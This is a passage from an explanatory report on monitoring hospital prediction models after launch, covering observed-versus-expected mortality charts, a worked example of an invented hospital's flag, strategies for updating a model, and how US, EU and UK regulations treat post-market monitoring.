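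Hospitals found problems with care less often after repeated alerts for the same condition than after single alerts (52% vs. 75%). A lasting mismatch between the model and the hospital would explain this, because it would keep triggering alerts regardless of the quality of care.

### Did observed deaths rise or expected deaths fall?

Plotting observed and expected deaths separately gives the quickest clue to why a mortality ratio has changed. Mohammed and Stevens did this for two jointly managed English hospitals, in Shrewsbury and Telford, whose combined ratio had risen from 0.99 to 1.18 in a year. Observed deaths had barely changed at either hospital, but expected deaths had fallen, particularly at Telford, where the ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.30.

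Either Telford's patients had become less ill or the model was underestimating their risk. Their average age and the share of emergency admissions were stable, and patients were staying longer, which does not suggest milder illness. But staff were recording fewer diagnoses per patient, so patients appeared healthier in the data the model used. Mohammed and Stevens conclude that coding explains some of the rise, though they cannot say how much.

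Their explanation is convincing for Telford but fits Shrewsbury less well. Staff there were recording more diagnoses, which should have raised expected deaths, yet expected deaths were below average for eight months in a row.

### A flag in March

Suppose the invented hospital plots its March results in mid-May. The model predicted 16.5 deaths and 29 patients died, so z is 3.4 and the hospital flags the model.

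The flag could be due to chance, but this is unlikely. In a typical month, a flag for too many deaths is about 24 times as likely when every patient's risk has risen by a quarter as when the model is right. If the analyst had put the chance of such a rise at 10% before the flag, it would now be about 73%. The analyst decides to keep the April to June results separate as a fresh test.

The data check finds a fault within an hour. Only 10 patients scored 45%, instead of the usual 20 patients, because the laboratory feed had stopped sending blood results for the others. With the missing results restored, the model predicts 20 deaths and z drops to 2.3, which is inside the limits.

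Correcting March's scores removes only 3.5 of the 12.5 excess deaths, though many investigations would stop there. January and February had 25 and 24 deaths, also above the 20 expected in each month. The hospital's own records show the same rise as the death register, so a change in recording is unlikely. April to June had 75 deaths against 60 expected, giving a z of 2.2, and nobody had selected those months for being high. For the whole half-year, with March's scores corrected, z is 3.5.

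Deaths exceed predictions in all three risk groups, so the calibration slope doesn't help identify the cause. The analyst then compares patients by ward, diagnosis and where they came from. A community team that treated nursing home residents closed in January, and the hospital has since admitted about 60 residents a month instead of four. These residents have the usual mix of predicted risks.

| January to June | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | O/E ratio |
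|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home residents | 18 | 48 | 2.67 |
| Everyone else | 102 | 105 | 1.03 |
| All patients | 120 | 153 | 1.28 |

The excess among residents is too large (z = 8.1) to be the kind of high ratio that appears by chance when you compare enough subgroups. It was also about the same in both quarters, with 25 deaths and then 23, against 9 expected each time.

### Worse care or a worse model?

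The analyst now knows where the gap is but not whether the model underestimates residents' risk or the hospital treats them badly. Residents could be 2.67 times as likely to die as their scores imply even with good care, or their scores could be right and poor care could multiply their risk by 2.67. Both would result in 48 deaths, so neither the chart nor any statistic based only on predictions and deaths can show which is true.

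Comparing units can help distinguish a fault in the model from poor care. Suppose a neighbouring hospital has used the same model for years and has an O/E ratio of 2.5 among its own nursing home residents. A fault in the model would explain the high ratio in both places, while poor care would explain it only if care were equally poor in both. If the neighbour's ratio were 1.0, poor local care would be the greater concern.

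When one unit is compared with another, both must count deaths equally well. Mohammed and Stevens recall that children's heart surgery in Oxford once appeared to have high mortality because records in the national database were incomplete. Oxford's own data were good, which may have made it look worse than hospitals that missed some of their deaths.

A second model of the same outcome helps if it uses different information. If a model that includes a frailty score predicts 45 deaths among the residents, close to the 48 observed, the original model is probably failing to account for frailty. A second model based on the same blood results and diagnoses as the original would also fail to account for it, so agreement between the two would be little evidence that either is right.

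Comparing subgroups can also help show whether an excess of events comes from the care or the model. An excess on one ward, or among weekend admissions, suggests a problem with care, while an excess among patients with a particular characteristic, wherever they are treated, suggests a problem with the model. For example, after Harold Shipman's murders, an analysis found 11 other family doctors whose patients died at roughly comparable rates. Later investigations attributed the excess to the number of their patients who died in nursing homes.

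None of this is conclusive for the invented hospital, because the frailty model may have been built on patients who also received poor care. It would then predict the resulting deaths and make them look unavoidable. The hospital has to get the remaining evidence from outside the chart, for example by checking how long residents waited for antibiotics. Reviewers should also read the notes of similar patients who survived, ideally without knowing who died. If they find no more delays for residents than for others, the hospital can reasonably conclude that the model is the main problem.

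### What to tell the wards

Ward staff need to know whether to trust the scores while all this is going on. At Mayo Clinic, the team behind Control Tower sends them a message with one of four colours, as Faust describes:

- blue: the tool is working normally
- green: something minor has changed, such as the screen layout
- yellow: performance may be worse, for example because scores are a day old, so staff should use their discretion
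- red: there is a serious error, such as a predictor missing entirely from the model's input, and staff should not use the tool until it is fixed

At the invented hospital, the missing blood results would justify red, at least for patients without them. After the repair, yellow would be right, with a specific warning that the scores are too low for nursing home residents. A general warning to be careful would be much less useful, because staff would not know which patients' scores were wrong or whether they were too high or too low.

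The best time to write these rules is before launch. Faust notes that one colleague may dismiss a 5% shift in a predictor while another wants to act at once. His team discussed such cases by email and recommends agreeing on the smallest shift that requires action. The team also sorted errors into technical failures, shifts with a known cause, shifts with no known cause, and loss of performance, because similar errors tend to need similar responses. During the pandemic, when the clinic furloughed IT staff, repairs that usually took a day took up to a week. A plan should therefore also cover how wards will work without the model.

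A written plan can set deadlines and specify who may switch the model off, although it cannot cover every cause of a flag. Without a plan, the people who decide how serious a flag is may be those who would have to do the extra work.

### Choosing a remedy

The fix should depend on what caused the flag. The checklist in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends correcting how variables are matched after a software change, recalibrating when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining on recent patients after a new treatment is introduced. Faust also advises fixing data faults before considering retraining. If the invented hospital had refitted its model to March's records, it would have built the laboratory fault into the new version.

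The table gives the data each action needs at the invented hospital.

| Action | When it fits | Outcome data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The gap is small or may be chance | None yet, but set an end date, such as three months |
| Change the alert threshold | Ranking is good but alerts go to too many or too few patients | None to restore the number of alerts; as for the intercept to restore the intended risk |
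| Adjust the intercept | Risks are too high or too low by a similar factor in the odds | 6 to 7 months to know the factor to within about 20% |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Risks are also too extreme or too timid | A year to know the slope to within about 0.1 |
| Refit | The effects of individual predictors have changed | Perhaps two years for a model with 15 coefficients |
| Suspend | Inputs are broken, or wrong scores could cause serious harm | None |

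Changing the threshold is a useful stopgap when only the supplier can change the scores. If the true odds of death are 1.43 times the predicted odds, a hospital that wants alerts at a true risk of 40% would set the threshold at a predicted risk of 32%. The displayed risks will still be too low, which matters if doctors quote them to families.

Adjusting the intercept for everyone would still leave nursing home residents dying at 2.1 times the predicted rate, and it would make everyone else's predicted risks too high. A separate intercept for residents would multiply their predicted odds of death by about 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.9 to 6.1. This estimate is imprecise, but using it is far better than leaving their scores alone. The hospital should first make sure that poor care is not causing the extra deaths, or the update will build avoidable deaths into the predicted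 risks. If a gap between predicted and observed deaths exists because staff act on the scores, an update can also undo the benefit of their actions.

### Three tests of updating on real records

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) found that the simplest updates did best. The researchers used American registry data to test how a model of death within a year of lung transplantation would have performed if it had been updated every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's.

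| Quarterly update | Coefficients re-estimated | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Whichever update a series of tests selected | 7 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting the model every quarter was no better than leaving it untouched, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper concludes that every form of updating was better than none. The refitted model had the same Brier score as the untouched one and ranked patients less well. Its calibration slope was close to zero, so its predictions had almost no relation to who died. Each refit used only four deaths per coefficient. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had a large rise in creatinine, one of the predictors, so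 those quarters contained no information about its effect. When each refit used the latest eight quarters, or about 32 deaths per coefficient, the slope rose to 0.76 and the Brier score matched that of recalibration.

The replay also gave updating an advantage it would not have in practice. A real hospital must wait a year to learn a patient's one-year outcome, so it could not have updated the model in time for the next quarter.

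*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the New York study of patients with Covid-19, avoided this problem by waiting for the 28-day follow-up to end before each update. Its threshold for updating was an average gap of 3 percentage points between predicted and observed risk in its 2,000-patient window. Over 25,677 patients, the three original models had average gaps of 11 to 12 points, so using them could have led to worse decisions than treating everyone or no one. Adjusting only the intercept cut the gaps to about 2 points and worked almost as well as any other method. Survival had risen from 77% in the early data to 89%, so most of the error was in the overall level of predicted risk.

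Refitting worked much better here than after lung transplantation, probably because there were more deaths. A typical window had about 220, and one of the models used only six patient measurements, so it had roughly 30 deaths per coefficient. The two studies suggest that a hospital with fewer deaths per coefficient should recalibrate instead of refitting, although two studies are not enough to establish a general rule.

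In *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022) replayed 112,972 visits to four hospitals, retraining sepsis models after every 4,000 or 6,000 patients. All worked for Dascena, a company that develops such algorithms. By the end of a replay that began in July 2020, during the pandemic, the retrained decision-tree model had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.811 for the original. The difference was smaller in a replay that began in January 2021 (0.874 against 0.853). Retraining had mixed effects on neural networks and sometimes lowered their AUC.

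They also tested what happens when the definition of sepsis changes. Retraining on a mix of old records labelled under the previous definition and new records labelled under the new one made the model worse than the original at most steps. Relabelling all the old records before retraining gave a final AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the original model. A hospital that changes how it records an outcome should therefore relabel its past data before retraining, if it still has the information to do so.

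Rahmani and colleagues conclude that retraining every couple of months is probably enough, but they chose the intervals arbitrarily and did not compare them with shorter or longer ones.

### When updating chases noise

Suppose the invented model is perfectly accurate, but the hospital resets its intercept every month to match the previous month's deaths. After a month with 26 deaths, the model predicts 26 for the next month, although the true average is still 20. Chance now affects both the prediction and the outcome, so the standard deviation of the difference between them rises from 3.9 to 5.5 deaths. With the usual limits, false alarms become about ten times as frequent, occurring in one month in 30. If each false alarm leads to another update, the model keeps changing.

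Updating the intercept improves predictions on average only if the real error is larger than the error in estimating it. The typical estimation error in the odds of death is 29% with one month of data, 16% with a quarter's and 8% with a year's. Updating on one month of data therefore makes sense only when the model is badly wrong.

Jenkins and colleagues point out that longer windows have a drawback too, because if risk changes steadily, a model fitted to five years of data is calibrated to the middle of that period. They also note that if a model changes with every new patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient.

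Updating a model only after detecting a change is a sensible compromise. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, compared this with updating at fixed intervals, using a model that predicts death in hospital and records from seven Toronto hospitals. Updates triggered by a shift in the model's outputs worked better, and retraining on the previous 60 days of data worked best. Training for too long made the model overfit recent patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

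The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports that triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, this would mean the unchanged model had an AUC of at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The trigger also doesn't use outcomes, so it would not detect a rise in deaths among patients whose scores look normal, as in the example of the invented hospital.

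### Restarting the chart

When a model is updated, its chart needs new limits. If the hypothetical hospital corrects the scores of nursing home residents, expected deaths rise from 20 to 25 a month and sigma from 3.9 to 4.2, so the limits for a flag become 12 and 38 deaths. If staff kept the old upper limit of 32, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 16 months.

The analyst should leave the patients used for the update off the new chart to avoid the problem with Reading's recalibrated charts. The hospital fitted its correction to patients admitted from January to June, so it can test the correction on patients admitted in July and August before switching. The new chart begins with the first patients scored by the new version. Patients scored by the old version stay on the old chart until their follow-up ends.

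After a model is updated, its CUSUM should restart at zero with a newly simulated limit, because the update has changed the mix of predicted risks. Some analysts instead restart it halfway to the limit, which detects a failed update sooner but causes more early false alarms. An EWMA of the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) restarts at 1.

Running the old version in the background is also useful, because its ratio of observed to expected deaths provides a fixed baseline for detecting slow drift that repeated updates would otherwise hide. Jenkins and colleagues add that comparing hospitals' performance requires a standard method of adjusting for case mix, so a continually updated model may be unsuitable for this.

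## Who monitors in practice and what regulators ask

Most American hospitals with predictive models say they check them after launch, though the national figures include little detail on how. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024. Of those, 58% had carried out "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" on all or most of their models, and about 20% on some or a few. Another 18% didn't know, which leaves roughly 3% that reported none.

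The true rate of continuing monitoring is probably lower. The question covered any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that tested a model once, years ago, could give the same answer as one that plots an O/E ratio every month. The survey had no questions about statistical methods or control limits. Almost a fifth of respondents did not know whether anyone checked the models, which is worrying because the survey was aimed at the person who knew most about each hospital's IT.

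*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of gaps in American regulation, states that only 58.1% of hospitals monitor and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The 58.1% appears to include only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, not those that checked some. Chang and colleagues list no questions that mention drift detection, so their survey cannot support the statement about it.

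Among hospitals with predictive models, 38% of independent hospitals had checked all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. Many independent hospitals are also small, so they have few events and need to monitor for the longest time.

Three-quarters of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Only 41% included IT staff, which seems a mistake because most of the faults in Mayo Clinic's published error log concerned computing.

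The 2024 figures are still the latest national ones on monitoring. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the 2025 survey, in which about two-thirds of hospitals used predictive AI, but it covers adoption and suppliers, not monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited and that its own advice is a synthesis of wider literature, not a set of tested standards.

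### Stanford's plan for each model

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. Integrity monitoring checks for downtime, software errors and side effects of changes to other IT systems. Performance monitoring checks whether the system stays accurate as care and input data change. Impact monitoring checks whether clinicians and patients still benefit from the system.

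For each part, a written plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. A plan for the invented hospital might look like this.

| Part | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Patients scored and missing blood results | Daily | IT staff | Repair the feed and warn the wards |
| Performance | O/E ratio with three-sigma limits | Monthly | Analyst, then a senior doctor | Investigate, then repair or recalibrate |
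| Impact | Deaths on wards with alerts and on wards still waiting for them | Yearly | Committee | Keep, change or retire the model |

Separating performance from impact is particularly useful when treatment changes the outcome. Successful treatment lowers the O/E ratio, so the model looks worse on the performance row. The impact row would show that treatment explains the drop, and a committee that sees both rows is less likely to lose the benefit by recalibrating the model to the lower event rate.

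Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that some health systems lack, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that most health systems have neither the staff nor the funding to monitor comprehensively. It describes organisations that assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional, though a small hospital may have no data scientist.

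### What the vendor and the hospital can see

Hospitals often buy the models they have to monitor. Richwine and colleagues reported that in 2025, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their electronic records, 68% used models from other companies and 55% had developed some themselves. The categories overlap, so one hospital may depend on several vendors.

| | Vendor | Hospital |
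|---|---|---|
| Equation, training data and version changes | Yes | Often only what the vendor discloses |
| Inputs and scores | Only if the hospital shares them | Yes, if it stores them |
| Outcomes and treatment | Seldom, without a data agreement | Yes, after a delay |
| Local changes, such as a new laboratory code | Only if someone reports them | Yes, if departments tell each other |
| Number of events | Large, if many customers share outcomes | Often too small to detect modest errors |

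*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability, and that the organisations adopting a tool check whether it is safe in their workflow. The paper acknowledges that data held in separate organisations may limit this division of work. The limit is severe for prediction models, because developers would be responsible for detecting drift but usually lack the outcome data.

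A vendor that received outcomes from its customers could detect a widespread rise in risk much sooner than a single hospital could. Suppose 50 hospitals like the invented one use the same model and report their deaths. The vendor expects 1,000 deaths a month, with a standard deviation of about 27. If every patient's risk rises by a quarter, about 250 more patients die each month than predicted, and the vendor can flag the model after the first month. A single hospital would take 16 months on average to detect the same rise. But if the rise affects only one of the 50 hospitals, it adds five deaths a month to the vendor's total, which is too few to notice, so hospitals still need their own charts.

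Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) explains that nearly all methods for judging a radiology model's confidence in real time need its training data, internal weights or intermediate outputs, which hospitals can rarely get from commercial products. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the brief suggests having five independent models read the same scan and warning the radiologist to be careful when their readings disagree with the product's. This helps with a single scan, but agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since all six models may miss the same kind of bleed.

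A hospital can chart predicted and observed deaths using only stored scores and outcomes, without access to the model's internals. It needs more information to investigate why the chart has triggered an alert. Without the equation, it cannot refit the model or test each predictor's effect. Without notice of version changes, it may search for weeks for a cause that the vendor could have identified immediately. It is best to agree on access to the equation and notice of version changes in the contract, while the hospital can still choose another product.

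### What the law requires

The main device rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain set no general limit for the gap between predicted and observed events. They mostly place duties on manufacturers, and they do not specify which statistics to use.

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some decision-support software, partly on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so some hospital models fall outside the device rules. For devices, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This reporting is better at detecting equipment failures, such as a broken infusion pump, than miscalibrated models. If true risks are a quarter higher than predicted, nobody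 can attribute a particular death to the error, so there may be no incident to report.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic record systems to disclose information about the predictive models they supply, including how and how often a model's validity is monitored. The rule does not prescribe a test. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these disclosures, so hospitals would be wise to require them in their contracts.

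The FDA has so far asked more questions about monitoring than it has answered. On 30 September 2025, it requested public comment on practical ways to detect, assess and correct changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency also does its own research on detecting changed inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of changes (FDA, *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*). Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, though FDA guidance is normally nonbinding.

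Voluntary standards go somewhat further. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began offering an AI certification in 2026. One of the certification's five areas is monitoring and validation of safety performance, and the others are governance, data management, bias, and transparency and training (HIT Consultant, 2026).

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes, including prediction and prognosis. Manufacturers need a surveillance plan with indicators, threshold values, and a method for establishing whether incidents have become significantly more frequent or severe. These requirements are closer to a control chart than anything in the American rules, but the manufacturer chooses the thresholds and the method. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid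 most of the regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that it reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices with AI that need outside certification. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, so whether a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes will depend largely on those instructions. The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed exempting medical devices from most of them. Hospitals should therefore check the current timetable.

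In Great Britain, regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices, including software, to run a surveillance system and report serious incidents and worrying trends. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 also requires NHS organisations to manage the risks of the health software they deploy, including software that is not a medical device. The standard does not specify which monitoring chart to use.

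### ECRI's project with the FDA

The FDA has hired ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, to find out how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the evaluation framework. Its existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has received the first ones.

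According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so results will not be available for a long time. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, a Taiwanese news report based on the American trade press.

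Schabacker did not name any hospitals or give a timetable or the contract's value. Yesil and 康 do not say which devices ECRI will follow, which measures it will use or how large a decline would count as a problem. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure, not enforcing rules.

The project may also leave out many of the models that hospitals use to predict deterioration or readmission, because it concerns AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices, and Stanford HAI puts radiology's share at about 76%. Most radiology tools detect something already present in an image, and their errors show up differently from those of a model that predicts death within 30 days. Twelve months of data also include each season only once, which makes it hard to distinguish a bad winter from drift. The project could still compare the same product across many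 sites, which no single hospital can do.

### A required minimum or local judgment

The first argument for a legal minimum of monitoring is that patients cannot know whether their hospital has compared the model's predictions with outcomes, and the hospitals least likely to have done so are often those with the fewest resources. When monitoring is voluntary, the hospital that looks for faults also bears the cost, while the vendor's other customers benefit from what it finds. Dolin and colleagues want statistically valid monitoring to become standard, and Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

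Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is reasonable for product testing but weaker for calibration in a particular hospital, which the maker cannot measure unless the hospital shares its outcomes.

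Supporters of local judgment can point out that one threshold would suit very few hospitals. Suppose a regulator required an investigation whenever the yearly O/E ratio exceeded 1.2. The invented hospital's short-stay ward, with six expected deaths a year, would have to investigate a perfectly accurate model about one year in four. A three-sigma rule applied everywhere would be too sensitive for a very large network and not sensitive enough for the ward.

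The other objection is cost, because a small hospital that cannot afford a required analysis may switch off a useful model. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that poor regulation could delay lifesaving products or add needless expense, but also accepts that unpredictable AI devices endanger patients if nobody monitors them after launch. It proposes low-cost surveillance of selected devices.

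These objections are convincing against requiring a single method or threshold, but much less so against requiring hospitals to monitor. A sensible minimum would require every hospital to keep a list of its models, store each score with the model's version, report observed and expected events once a year with an interval around their ratio, and name someone who can suspend the model. None of this requires a data scientist on staff. Vendors would have to announce version changes and, for widely used models, pool the outcomes hospitals send them. Each hospital could choose its own charts and limits, provided it recorded how often they would raise a false alarm and how large an error would probably go undetected.
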